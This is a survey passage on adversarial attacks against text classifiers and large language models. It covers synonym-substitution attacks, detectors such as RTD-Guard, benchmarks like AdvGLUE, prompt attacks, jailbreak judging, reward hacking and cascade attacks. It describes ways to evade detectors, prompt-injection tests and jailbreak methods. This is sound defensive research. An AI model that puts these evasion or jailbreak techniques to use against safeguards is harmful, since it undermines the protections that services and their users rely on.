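Here δ is the change in the input, M is the steepest possible slope, and T is the largest possible curvature. M already limits the slope everywhere, so the first term is a valid bound by itself, and adding the second can only loosen it. Any benefit must come from the penalty's effect on training.

The 90.7% isn't a certified figure in the sense used above. It is accuracy under one attack, the particle swarm, on texts that the model had labelled correctly beforehand. A certificate would have to cover every allowed edit, including those that the swarm never tried. To compare methods fairly, one can multiply by clean accuracy, which estimates the share of all texts that survive. These results are for a convolutional network:

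| Dataset | Method | Clean accuracy | Correct texts that survive | All texts that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo! Answers | GBM | 72.8% | 67.3% | 49% |
| Yahoo! Answers | S-GBT | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57% |
| IMDB | GBM | 90.2% | 84.3% | 76% |
| IMDB | S-GBT | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73% |

On Yahoo! Answers, S-GBT's lead over GBM shrinks from 23 percentage points to 8, and on IMDB S-GBT falls behind. For an LSTM on IMDB, however, it still leads after the conversion. Bouri and colleagues tested three query-based attacks, so nobody yet knows how the method fares against an attacker who uses gradients or looks for large changes in the word vectors.

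### Spelling correction and common synonyms

Repair defences clean the input without changing the classifier. Unicode normalisation removes some encoding tricks, and a spelling corrector can turn "beuatiful" back into "beautiful". Pruthi and colleagues placed a word-recognition model in front of BERT, which raised its accuracy under their one-character attack from 45.8% to 75%. A more accurate word-recognition model didn't always make the classifier more robust, because robustness also depends on how many different outputs an attacker can get from that model by varying the typos.

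Spelling correction doesn't help against word substitution. A method called FGWS tries to detect these attacks by looking for rare words, since many substitutes are rare. It replaces rare words with their most common synonyms, so "spotless" might become "clean", and flags the text if the classifier's confidence changes sharply.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, tested FGWS at a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of ordinary texts. It caught 88% to 91% of texts altered by PWWS but only 62% to 65% of those altered by BAE. BAE chooses replacements using BERT, which tends to suggest common words, and these leave FGWS little to replace. An attacker who knew about the defence could get the same advantage by adding a minimum word frequency to the attack's constraints.

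### RTD-Guard

Zhu and colleagues' own detector, published in March 2026, looks for words that don't fit their context. It uses ELECTRA, a language model whose training consists of spotting words that another model has swapped into a sentence. An attack leaves similar traces, so ELECTRA needs no further training. The detector works as follows:

1. ELECTRA gives every token a probability of being a replacement.
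2. The detector masks the five most suspicious tokens.
3. It queries the classifier with the original and masked texts.
4. If the confidence in the original prediction changes by more than about 0.3, it flags the text.

In one example, an attack changed "fraud squad chief" to "hoax battalion leiter" in a news item, and the classifier switched its label from science and technology to world news with 54% confidence. When the defence masked the suspicious words, the classifier chose science and technology with 96% confidence. Its confidence in world news had therefore fallen by at least 50 percentage points, enough for the defence to flag the item.

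Masking five words seldom changes the prediction for an ordinary text this much. Earlier detectors masked the words that mattered most to the prediction, which in an ordinary review are the words that carry its sentiment. The words ELECTRA flags as odd in an ordinary text are more often names and rare terms.

The table gives detection rates at 10% false alarms for three datasets and four attacks on BERT. TFAdjusted is the stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built from human judgments:

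| Attack | FGWS | RTD-Guard |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 82–85% | 98–99% |
| PWWS | 88–91% | 98% |
| BAE | 62–65% | 98–99% |
| TFAdjusted | 64–80% | 96–100% |

RTD-Guard needs only two queries per text. It processed 2,444 news items in 35 seconds, compared with 9 seconds for the classifier alone and 384 for a detector that deletes each word in turn.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is too high for most services. Suppose one message in 1,000 is adversarial. Among 100,000 messages, the detector would catch about 98 of the 100 attacks but also flag 9,990 non-adversarial messages, so about 99% of its alarms would be false. A service could use a flag to trigger a slower check, but it couldn't block every flagged message. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, but the detector would miss more attacks.

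Zhu and colleagues tested the detector only against attackers who can query the classifier but don't try to avoid detection. ELECTRA is public, so a real attacker could run it locally and reject any substitute it flags as suspicious, much as Tonni and colleagues added a model of human suspicion to TextFooler. The attacker could also change more than five words, so that masking five would leave enough changes to keep the wrong label. Either tactic would probably make the attack harder to complete, but the published detection rates don't measure how much harder.

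## Large language models used as classifiers

A large language model can classify text without training for the task. The developer writes a prompt, such as "Is this review positive or negative?", adds the review, and reads the label from the model's answer. With access to the model's probabilities, the developer can instead compare how likely the answers "positive" and "negative" are. A developer with labelled examples can also fine-tune the model, as with BERT.

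Researchers developed most of the attacks and defences described so far on BERT or smaller networks. Three kinds of transfer determine how much of that work applies to language models:

- Adversarial texts made against a small model may also fool a language model.
- An attack method, such as TextFooler's search, may succeed when it runs against the language model itself.
- Findings about defences may hold for language models too.

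A language model that resists previously generated adversarial texts may still be easy to attack directly, as BERT was after A2T training.

### AdvGLUE

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial GLUE*, built a set of adversarial texts called AdvGLUE, which later studies used to test whether such texts transfer. It covers five GLUE tasks: sentiment (SST-2), duplicate questions (QQP), and three kinds of inference between sentences (MNLI, QNLI and RTE). They made most of it in four steps:

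1. Run attacks such as TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack against three victim models: BERT, RoBERTa and a group of RoBERTa models that decide together.
2. Keep only texts that fool all three. Discard word-level edits that change more than 15% of the words, and paraphrases that score low on similarity.
3. Show each remaining text to five crowdworkers, and keep it if at least four agree on a label and that label is the original one.
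4. Add distracting phrases and examples written by people, for a total of 14 attack methods.

The filtering cut TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 from 95.4% to 9.0%. According to the paper's abstract, about 90% of the generated texts changed the meaning or misled people, but the paper's breakdown doesn't support this. The second step removed about 60% to 80% of the texts before anyone read them. The crowdworkers then rejected roughly 50% to 70% of the rest, which is still high.

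The test set has 4,978 texts and is private, while a smaller development set is public. The models of 2021 scored much lower on the test set than on ordinary GLUE. BERT's average score fell from 85.8 to 33.7, RoBERTa's from 91.4 to 50.2, and DeBERTa's from 92.7 to 60.9. BERT and RoBERTa were at a disadvantage because the benchmark contains texts chosen because they fooled similar models.

### ChatGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

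In *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT, which had no programming interface at the time, on 576 texts from the public development set. They reported an attack success rate of 39.9% on SST-2 and between 18.0% and 34.5% on the other four tasks, the lowest of the ten models they compared. These seem to be plain error rates, since 59 wrong answers out of all 148 SST-2 texts gives 39.9%. If so, they include texts that ChatGPT would have mislabelled without any edit.

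*DecodingTrust* (2023) avoids this problem by also testing the original texts. It used AdvGLUE's private test set and a new set called AdvGLUE++. To make AdvGLUE++, the researchers ran five word-level attacks against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, small chat models derived from Meta's LLaMA. The table shows average accuracy:

| Model | Original texts | AdvGLUE | AdvGLUE++ from Alpaca | AdvGLUE++ from Vicuna |
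|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier model on AdvGLUE | 92.7% | 65.8% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.1% | 67.4% | 49.2% | 50.4% |
| GPT-4 | 87.6% | 78.2% | 55.6% | 59.0% |

The AdvGLUE benchmark lowered GPT-4's accuracy by about 9 percentage points, compared with 27 for the best earlier model. Texts generated with TextFooler succeeded against GPT-4 24.9% of the time and those generated with TextBugger 9.4%, so some adversarial texts made for earlier models also work on GPT-4. Replacing "experienced" with "skilled" changed GPT-4's label for one review.

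The texts made against Alpaca and Vicuna lowered accuracy much more, perhaps because large language models share weaknesses that BERT doesn't have. But some of these texts may be mislabeled. On the duplicate questions made against Alpaca, GPT-4 got only 23.1% right, below the 50% expected from guessing. One explanation is that the edits often changed the correct answer, since replacing a word in one of two matching questions can easily make them ask different things. Small edits are less likely to change the correct label in sentiment classification, where GPT-4 scored 77.2% on the texts made against Alpaca, compared with 69.9% on AdvGLUE.

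### Results since 2025

Researchers still use these benchmarks. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), for instance, uses AdvGLUE++ to check whether compressing a language model makes it less robust. However, AdvGLUE scores for frontier models released in 2026, and TextFooler-style attacks on them, are hard to find and may not exist.

The closest recent tests alter texts without optimising the changes against a victim model. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash still did relatively well on multiple-choice law questions after a program replaced words with BERT's suggestions. The program didn't check which replacements confused Gemini, so the changes were closer to random noise than to an attack.

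*Training-Free versus Training-Based Intent Classification in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can identify the purpose of a prompt. GPT-4o rewrote mathematics problems with three levels of disguise, the hardest of which made them look like bug reports. GPT-5 classified 98% of the easy, 98% of the medium and 64% of the hard problems as mathematics, compared with 93%, 64% and 34% for the smaller GPT-5-Nano. However, a mathematics problem written as a bug report could reasonably count as a programming request.

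### Obstacles to a direct attack

TextFooler's search relies on small changes in the correct label's probability. An attacker with an open model can compute the probability of each possible answer after the prompt, as was done for AdvGLUE++. A service that returns only written answers gives the attacker hard-label access at best.

An attacker can estimate a probability by sending the same text many times, if the model's answers vary. With n repetitions, the standard error of the estimate is:

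√(p(1 − p)/n)

If the true probability is 0.9, an estimate from 100 repetitions has a standard error of 0.03. Removing an important word might lower the probability by only 0.02, which the attacker couldn't distinguish from chance. Repeating each query 100 times would also raise TextFooler's average for a short film review from 166 queries to 16,600.

Random answers are also a problem for researchers. If a model mislabels a review 1% of the time regardless of the edit, a search that stops at the first wrong answer has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of "succeeding" within 200 queries. To rule this out, a researcher has to submit the final text several times and report how often the model mislabels it.

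A language model can also give an answer outside the list of labels. GPT-4 sometimes called a review neutral when the prompt allowed only "positive" and "negative", and GPT-3.5 sometimes responded that a sentence made no sense. Counting these answers as errors gives a higher attack success rate than ignoring them.

### Direct attacks on language models

Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Large Language Models*, had white-box access, which removes most of these obstacles. They fine-tuned three families of open models on five classification tasks, then attacked them with synonyms:

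1. Compute the gradient of the loss for each word, and pick an influential word.
2. List possible replacements, and discard those whose vectors aren't similar enough to the original word's.
3. Try each remaining replacement, and measure how far it moves the text's vector along the gradient.
4. Keep the one that moves it furthest, and repeat with another word.

The table shows a selection of the success rates. DBpedia is a set of encyclopedia entries sorted by topic.

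| Model | Parameters | IMDB | SST-2 | DBpedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 60 million | 84.9% | 73.0% | 59.5% |
| T5 | 3 billion | 64.4% | 84.4% | 13.2% |
| OPT | 125 million | 23.0% | 15.9% | 27.9% |
| OPT | 13 billion | 15.0% | 18.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama | 7 billion | 13.5% | 15.3% | 23.3% |
| Llama | 13 billion | 13.0% | 15.7% | 26.6% |

Yang and colleagues' attack is probably weak against models like OPT and Llama. It fooled the smallest OPT model on only 23.0% of IMDB reviews, while TextFooler fooled BERT, which is about the same size, on 85.0%. The attack's low success rate is therefore little evidence that Llama is more robust than BERT, or of how these models would fare against a better search. Yang and colleagues conclude that T5's architecture is less robust than OPT's and Llama's, but their attack may suit T5 better.

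The paper gives two attack success rates for the 11-billion-parameter T5 on IMDB, 66.0% and 47.5%. The 66.0% may be a copying error, because it matches the figure for Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions. Flan-T5 was easier to fool than ordinary T5 at four of the five sizes. Storing the weights with less precision, which reduces the computing resources needed to run a model, changed the success rate by about 2 percentage points or less in the models that Yang and colleagues tested.

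LBA's 71.7% success rate against GPT-4o on short film reviews, with only 50 queries per text and no probabilities, is the best evidence that the attack method transfers. In a separate test, human readers gave about 70% of LBA's altered reviews their original label. If the same share applies here, LBA found real adversarial examples for about half of the reviews. This is much higher than the 24.9% for TextFooler's old texts against GPT-4, although the models and datasets differ.

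### Attacks on the prompt

A language model's instructions give an attacker a second place to make edits. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *PromptRobust*, adapted seven attacks, including TextFooler, BERT-Attack and DeepWordBug, to alter the instruction and leave the texts alone. The aim was to find one bad instruction that causes errors on many texts, much like a universal trigger. They measured the relative loss in performance:

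loss = 1 − (accuracy with altered prompt / accuracy with original prompt)

A fall from 90% to 60% is therefore a loss of 33%. On average, BERT-Attack caused a loss of 33%, TextFooler 31% and DeepWordBug 17%. The table shows the average loss over all seven attacks:

| Model | SST-2 | All datasets tested |
|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-large (0.8 billion parameters) | 4% | 13% |
| Flan-UL2 (20 billion) | 3% | 8% |
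| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 24% | 51% |
| Vicuna (13 billion) | 83% | 69% |
| ChatGPT | 17% | 18% |
| GPT-4 | 24% | 8% |

GPT-4's result isn't comparable with the others because Zhu and colleagues didn't run the search against it. Finding each altered prompt took an average of about 100 passes through the dataset, or some 87,000 calls for the 872 SST-2 texts, which they considered too expensive. Instead, they tested GPT-4 with the prompts that had worked on ChatGPT. Prompts made for one model transferred poorly between the other models. For example, the prompts BERT-Attack produced for ChatGPT reduced performance by only 5% on Flan-T5-large and 8% on Flan-UL2.

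The smallest model did much better than Vicuna, so size doesn't explain the differences. Both Flan models had received extensive supervised training on language tasks, which may have helped. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced the average loss from about 33% to 21%.

A spammer can't usually edit the instructions that a mail service gives its model, so these results don't measure evasion in the ordinary sense. Zhu and colleagues say they wanted to imitate real users' mistakes and varied wording. The results are most useful to developers, who can test several versions of a prompt before choosing one. *PromptBench* (2023) describes a software library that includes all seven attacks.

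### Larger models and adversarial training

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models are harder to fool. Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters were fine-tuned on six classification tasks, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of them. The attacks added tokens to the end of each text. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) chose ten tokens using gradients, and BEAST chose 25 using beam search.

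Increasing model size alone improved robustness on some tasks but not on others. On IMDB reviews, GCG fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, the success rate was higher against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was to say which of two words is longer. The pattern was even less clear for Qwen2.5.

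Adversarial training helped much more consistently. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model, added 200 of the resulting texts to a pool, and trained on a mixture of attacked and ordinary texts. On several tasks, five rounds lowered the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%. Accuracy on ordinary texts usually stayed the same or improved, but it fell by 15 percentage points when Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on TextFooler's texts. Howe and colleagues' attack appended tokens, which seldom changes the correct label, so their training set probably had fewer wrong labels than one made by substituting words.

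Models trained against GCG also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker put the adversarial string near the end of the text instead of at the very end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. No model reliably stayed robust when the string came at the start. Similarly, adversarial training protected BERT best against the attack used in training.

Howe and colleagues also compared the computing costs of attack and defence. For a given model size, they found roughly this relationship on the spam task:

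compute needed to attack ∝ (compute spent on adversarial training)ˢ, with s < 1

Attack compute here means the compute needed for an attack to succeed 2% of the time. If s were 0.5, doubling the training compute would make the attacker use only 1.4 times as much. The attacker therefore has the advantage if both sides double their compute and the model stays the same size. Larger models took more compute to attack after training, and Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain the advantage if this trend continues.

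Tamber and colleagues found a similar limit on adversarial training in language models that score texts. Training against typos or token swaps didn't fully protect the models from an attacker who inserts whole sentences. Combining several kinds of training protected them better, sometimes more than training against only the attack used in the test.

Certified defences have made less progress. Bouri and colleagues derived S-GBT's bounds only for LSTMs and convolutional networks. The voting methods could in principle work with a language model, but CERT-ED runs its classifier on 1,000 copies of each text, and doing that with a large language model would take a great deal of computation.

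Warning the model about the attack in the prompt is easy, but it doesn't seem to work. *DecodingTrust* tested a prompt that warned the model about typos and synonym substitutions and asked it to ignore them. GPT-4's accuracy on AdvGLUE was 78.4% with the warning and 78.2% without it, while GPT-3.5's fell from 67.4% to 64.1%.

A robust large model also helps only if it receives the text. Some services save money by sending each text to a small model first and using a larger one only if the small model's answer seems unreliable, so they can share the small model's weaknesses. In *When Efficiency Backfires*, Sun, Chen and Li (2026) attacked such systems by adding a string that targets both the small model and the part that decides whether to call the large one. The attack lowered accuracy by up to 84.6%.

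### Longer reasoning

Some language models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and developers can let them reason for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They gave the models no adversarial training for these tests and measured how often each attack worked over repeated samples.

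In one set of tests, the models had to solve arithmetic problems and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker wrote that text to try to make the model answer "42" or give the correct answer plus one. Adding more examples of wrong answers made the attack stronger, but for any fixed number of examples, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. The success rate also fell this way in most tests where a web page contained instructions to output a particular word.

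Forty people also tried to make o1-preview break its content rules at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. On average, they needed 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, around 16 at the three middle levels, and almost 23 at the highest. The researchers then tried each successful prompt at the other four levels. These prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 30% at the second, but only 19% to 21% at the top three.

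Each percentage is based on 80 prompts, so the differences among the top three levels could easily be due to chance. The difference between the lowest and highest levels is less likely to be.

Longer reasoning didn't always help:

- When a rule was ambiguous, the attacker could rephrase a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rule. More reasoning barely reduced the success rate.
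- In a few arithmetic tests, a little reasoning made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning to work out the wrong answer that the attacker wanted.
- A "think less" attack tried to make the model stop reasoning early. It worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.
- An attacker who could feed optimised vectors directly into the model still often succeeded if they used enough of them.

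Zaremba and colleagues tested image classification but not word substitution in text. In the arithmetic and web-page tests, the attacker adds instructions that conflict with the task, and a model that reasons can notice and ignore them. A synonym attack contains no such instructions. Reasoning might still help a model recognize that a "spotless" performance is good, but these experiments don't show whether it does. The result for ambiguous rules seems more relevant to moderation, where people often disagree about whether a comment is abusive.

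Later studies suggest that the benefit of longer reasoning depends on the model and on what the attacker can see. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that longer reasoning also helped smaller open models, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3, but consistently made them less robust when the attacker could read the reasoning. A classifier that returns only a label would normally keep its reasoning hidden. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example from adversarial training.

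### Why newer models score better

GPT-4's higher score on AdvGLUE could reflect greater robustness, but it could also come from better overall accuracy, exposure to the benchmark during training, or a weak test.

GPT-4 scored 10.8 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on AdvGLUE, but general accuracy explains most of that lead, because GPT-4 was already 8.5 points ahead on the original texts. The comparison with older models is stronger evidence of real robustness. GPT-4's AdvGLUE score was 89% of its score on the original texts, whereas DeBERTa's was 66% of its ordinary GLUE score.

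A language model may have seen AdvGLUE's source texts in training, because they are public. The test set is private, but its word-level attacks changed no more than 15% of the words in a text, so a model that had memorised the original and its label might recognise the altered version and repeat the label. Wang, Hu and colleagues worried that ChatGPT's training data might include all of GLUE, but they didn't measure the effect.

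Two results suggest that memorised labels aren't the main reason for GPT-4's score. GPT-4 classified only 87.6% of the original texts correctly, less than the best earlier model, and a model that had memorised the labels should have done better. It did badly on AdvGLUE++, even though that benchmark is also built from GLUE texts. Neither result rules out some benefit from exposure to the texts. A better test would be to attack texts written after the model's training ended and compare the loss of accuracy with the loss on GLUE.

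Weak tests are a more serious problem. AdvGLUE is a fixed set of texts, so it can't adapt to a new model's mistakes. Even a search run directly against the model can be too short. Tamber and colleagues found that their models looked misleadingly robust when the attacker had a small search budget. Their own attacks could test up to about 131,000 candidates per text. Few researchers could afford that many calls to a commercial language model, so the low success rates of attacks on such models may partly reflect limited searching.

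## Generative models and the systems built around them

An attacker can treat a language model that returns fixed labels like any other classifier, but most language models write free text, which has no label to flip. TextAttack's four parts (goal function, constraints, transformation and search method) can still describe an attack on such a model, though each part changes.

Much of the research concerns jailbreaks, which are attacks designed to make a model produce harmful text. Other attacks are designed to make a model give false answers or contradict a document it was given.

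### Judging the output

A classifier attack's goal function only has to compare two labels, but when a model generates free text, a person or a program has to decide whether the answer counts as a failure. Early jailbreak studies searched the answer for set phrases, while most later ones use another language model to judge it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four such judges with people. The study ran five attacks on four open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (refuses and explains why) to 5 (complies fully), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did little better than guessing. The paper gives their average accuracy as 53% in one place and 57% in another.

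The judges' error rate of nearly half doesn't apply to all outputs, because people rated only those that a fifth judge had already flagged as harmful. That sample left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge. But a flag alone is weak evidence that an attack worked, since by the paper's counts people considered only 1,437 of the flagged outputs (22%) harmful.

The study corrects for the judge's false positives by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful. With a precision of 22%, a reported success rate of 90% becomes about 20%. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N flagged outputs for the same request is harmful is 1 − 0.78ᴺ, which is 22% for one output and 92% for ten.

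Attacks that sample many outputs benefit most from a judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless outputs as harmful, an attack that samples 1,000 harmless outputs has a 63% chance of at least one false success. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per request. In one comparison, its reported success rate was the highest, but it fell to the lowest after correction for the judge's mistakes. Combining several judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them made the same mistake.

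The measured success rate also depends on the rating threshold. The threshold was 3, which meant that the model gave some relevant information with significant caveats. Raising it to 4 would lower the success rate for the same outputs. The raters also judged whether the model was trying to comply, so instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count as harmful.

### When the meaning has to survive

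An attack on a sentiment classifier has to preserve the review's meaning because the correct label depends on it. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that jailbreaks have no such requirement, because the model should not produce the harmful text for any input. For jailbreaks, the set of permitted inputs, A(x), therefore includes every possible text.

The candidates therefore don't need to be near-synonyms of any original wording. An attacker can add text, rewrite the whole request or spread it over several messages. Researchers still have to exclude trivial cases, such as a model repeating harmful text that the attacker supplied.

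The requirement returns when the right answer depends on the question. In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, models answer questions from supplied documents, and the attacker can change only the question. The new question q′ has to pass a test of equivalence in both directions:

q implies q′, and q′ implies q

The implication must hold in both directions, because "all the patients recovered" implies "some patients recovered" but not the reverse. A language model performs this test, which is too slow to run on thousands of candidates. The attacks that swap single tokens therefore use a faster similarity score during the search and apply the strict test at the end.

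The attacker looks for the permitted question with the highest average score for unfaithful answers. The score is an average because the model may answer differently each time. This search is the closest equivalent to a synonym attack on a classifier. In one of the attacks, a judge gives a point for each of five signs of an unfaithful answer. The study tested ten models, and the attacks reduced faithfulness to the documents by up to 50% for GPT-5-mini. However, some of the attacks rely on language models to judge both the question and the answer, so mistakes in either judgment could inflate the results.

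### Searching without a correct label

Attacks on a classifier search for text that lowers the probability of the correct label. Free-text output has no single correct label, so researchers have to choose another objective, such as the probability of one particular reply or a judge's score. Gradient attacks on chat models use the same basic estimate as HotFlip to find tokens that improve this objective.

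Improving the substitute may not make the output more harmful. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, people's ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed. Rando and colleagues say that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automated methods do, whereas automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people. A failed automated search is therefore weaker evidence of robustness for a chat model than for an image classifier.

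### Which measures still make sense

Some of the measures used for classifiers still work for free text, but most need more information to interpret:

| Measure | Use with free text |
|---|---|
| Attack success rate | useful if the study also reports the judge, its precision, the threshold and the number of samples |
| Accuracy under attack | useful only for tasks with checkable answers, such as arithmetic |
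| Perturbation rate | useful only if the input has to keep its meaning |
| Number of queries | useful, but finding an input and sampling outputs need separate counts |
| Clean accuracy | too narrow; a study also needs tests of general usefulness and needless refusals |
| Certified robustness | seldom available, because it needs a defined set of inputs and a precise test of failure |

Needless refusals matter because a chat model that refuses every request has a jailbreak success rate of zero but is useless. In a classifier, the same problem would show up as low clean accuracy.

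Toolkits for language models measure some of these things directly. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a library with 12 jailbreak attacks and a companion package of 13 judges. It offers several measurements that TextAttack and ART weren't designed to make:

- It scores free-text outputs for harmfulness, as IBM's ARES also does.
- It measures needless refusals, using safe requests that look harmful.
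- It records computing time and the number of arithmetic operations as well as queries, with separate totals for finding an input and sampling outputs.
- It can evaluate the attack at every step and over repeated samples, instead of judging only one final output.

The library compares attacks by effort because jailbreaks have no natural equivalent of a limit on distance from an original text. It would therefore be a poor replacement for TextAttack in a study of synonym substitution.

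Small differences between toolkits can also change the results. Some attacks choose token sequences that the tokenizer would never produce from ordinary text, a problem GBDA also had. Earlier toolkits checked the attacker's tokens separately and missed cases where those tokens merge with neighbouring text. *AdversariaLLM* checks the whole conversation, which ruled out another 2% of candidates and affected 94% of 3,000 attack runs. This check and other tokenization corrections together raised the measured success rate by up to 28% on some models.

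### Whether the field can make progress

In a paper subtitled "Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress", Rando and colleagues argue that security problems in language models are harder to define, solve and evaluate than the older problems with classifiers.

Adversarial problems are harder to define for generative models than for classifiers because people disagree about what counts as harmful and the input has no natural limit. They are harder to solve because an attacker has no exact quantity to optimise and a defender has no fixed set of inputs to certify. Evaluation is harder because judges make mistakes and companies change their models without notice. Researchers still haven't solved the much simpler problem of defending image classifiers against small pixel changes, so Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could produce little meaningful progress.

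The best reply, which they also discuss, is that artificial limits made the older problems simple. Researchers could set similar limits for language models, such as allowing only small changes to a sentence, but real attackers wouldn't obey them. On this view, the work is harder now because researchers are studying the problems that matter.

Rando and colleagues accept that demonstrating a real vulnerability is valuable even if nobody can measure it precisely. But they think scientific understanding requires narrower, well-defined problems, and that researchers who can't solve those are unlikely to solve the broader ones.

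Many attacks on text classifiers have misleading success rates, which suggests that a formal definition isn't enough. Narrowing the problem helps only if the test of success measures the right thing.

Another reply is that newer models are harder to attack. Rando and colleagues say that this may be true on average but that models have barely improved against the worst attacks. Rare failures also become more serious as models become more capable.

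### Retrievers, rerankers and reward models

Results on classifiers apply most directly to the parts of a language-model system that output a score or a choice. For example, small classifiers that screen a model's inputs or outputs have the same weaknesses as other text classifiers.

Tamber and colleagues chose to study scoring models partly because these models' failures are easy to test. An attack on a retriever or reranker succeeds if an irrelevant passage ranks first after editing. An attack on a reward model succeeds if an answer that people rejected outscores the one they preferred after the rejected answer is edited. Neither test needs a judge to decide whether a text is harmful.

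For several of their training methods, they made an edited copy x′ of each text x and added a penalty if the copy's score s(x′) was higher than the original's:

penalty = w × max(0, s(x′) − s(x))²

The weight w controls the strength of the training. The penalty is zero if the edit doesn't raise the score.

The table shows how training a reward model with 3 billion parameters affected four attacks. The first three columns give the success rate, with the average number of steps in brackets, counting each failed attack as 512 steps. The last column shows how often inserting an unrelated sentence raised a good answer's score by any amount. A model can fail this test much more easily, so the rates aren't comparable with the others.

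| Training | Typos and word edits | HotFlip swaps | Masked-model swaps | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
| Typos and word edits | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip swaps | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| Inserted text | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

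Training on HotFlip's swaps also helped against typos, and training on typos nearly doubled the number of steps HotFlip needed. Neither did much to stop swaps suggested by a masked language model, though these attacks took more steps than before. The combined training also included small changes to the word vectors.

In rerankers, protection against one kind of attack carried over less well to others. An inserted sentence raised a relevant passage's score 21.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.0% after training on typos. Training on inserted text reduced that rate to 0.2% but made the reranker slightly easier to attack with swaps and typos.

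These models lost little or no accuracy on ordinary tasks after adversarial training. The combined method raised the reranker's average score from 61.5 to 62.4 and lowered the reward model's from 63.3 to 62.9. Morris and colleagues got a much worse result when they trained an LSTM on TextFooler's examples. One likely reason for the difference is that the penalty compares two scores, so it doesn't require the edited text to keep its old label.

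Reward models need to be robust because developers use them to train chat models. During training, the chat model learns to write answers that score highly, which can include bad answers that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, and it resembles an evasion attack because the chat model produces text that the reward model misjudges.

Tamber and colleagues trained versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models, then used Gemini 3 Flash to compare their answers. In one comparison, Gemini rated the answers from the model trained with the more robust reward model better 46.1% of the time and the other model's answers better 39.9% of the time, with the rest tied. The advantage was statistically significant but small, and it depended on the judgment of another language model.

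### Cascades

A cascade runs a small model first and calls a large one only if a decision module, usually another small model, flags the first model's answer as unreliable. An attacker who fools both the first model and the decision module can keep the text from reaching the large model.

Sun and colleagues tested 33 cascades in their study from May 2026. In one of them, an added string had these effects:

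| Part of the system | Accuracy before | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 48.0% | 16.0% |
| Large model alone | 76.0% | 63.0% |
| Decision module | 86.5% | 18.0% |
| Whole cascade | 78.0% | 21.0% |

The cascade ended up 42 percentage points less accurate than the large model would have been alone. For two models, the difference is:

cascade's error rate − large model's error rate = s × (e_small − e_large)

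Here s is the share of texts that stop at the small model, and e_small and e_large are the two models' error rates on those texts. For example, if 70% of texts stopped there and the error rates were 95% and 35%, the difference would be 0.7 × (95 − 35) = 42 percentage points.

Before the attack, the cascade was 2 points more accurate than its largest model, although Sun and colleagues argue that a cascade is usually less accurate even without an attack. The small model must have done better than the large one on the texts it didn't pass on.

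An attacker can also raise a cascade's cost and running time by causing it to send easy texts to the large model. The largest increases were 148.9% in token cost and 108.9% in running time. They didn't coincide with the largest loss of accuracy, because stopping before the large model saves money, while using it corrects some errors. On a news-headline task, the attack that reduced accuracy most lowered it from 78% to 23% and cut the cost by 46%. The attack aimed at cost raised it by 67% and lowered accuracy only to 63%.

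The attacks also transferred to cascades of commercial models that Sun and colleagues couldn't inspect. Strings made for open models lowered the cascades' accuracy by 15.5 to 19.5 percentage points, compared with 3 to 7.5 points for the large models on their own.

Defences helped only partly. On the headline task, adding random noise to the attacked text's vectors raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 23% to 29%, and the best of three filters raised it to 50%. Stricter filtering caught more attacks but interfered with more ordinary texts. At its strictest setting, a filter that looks for unusually short tokens stopped about 79% of attacks but wrongly acted on 45.5% of ordinary texts.
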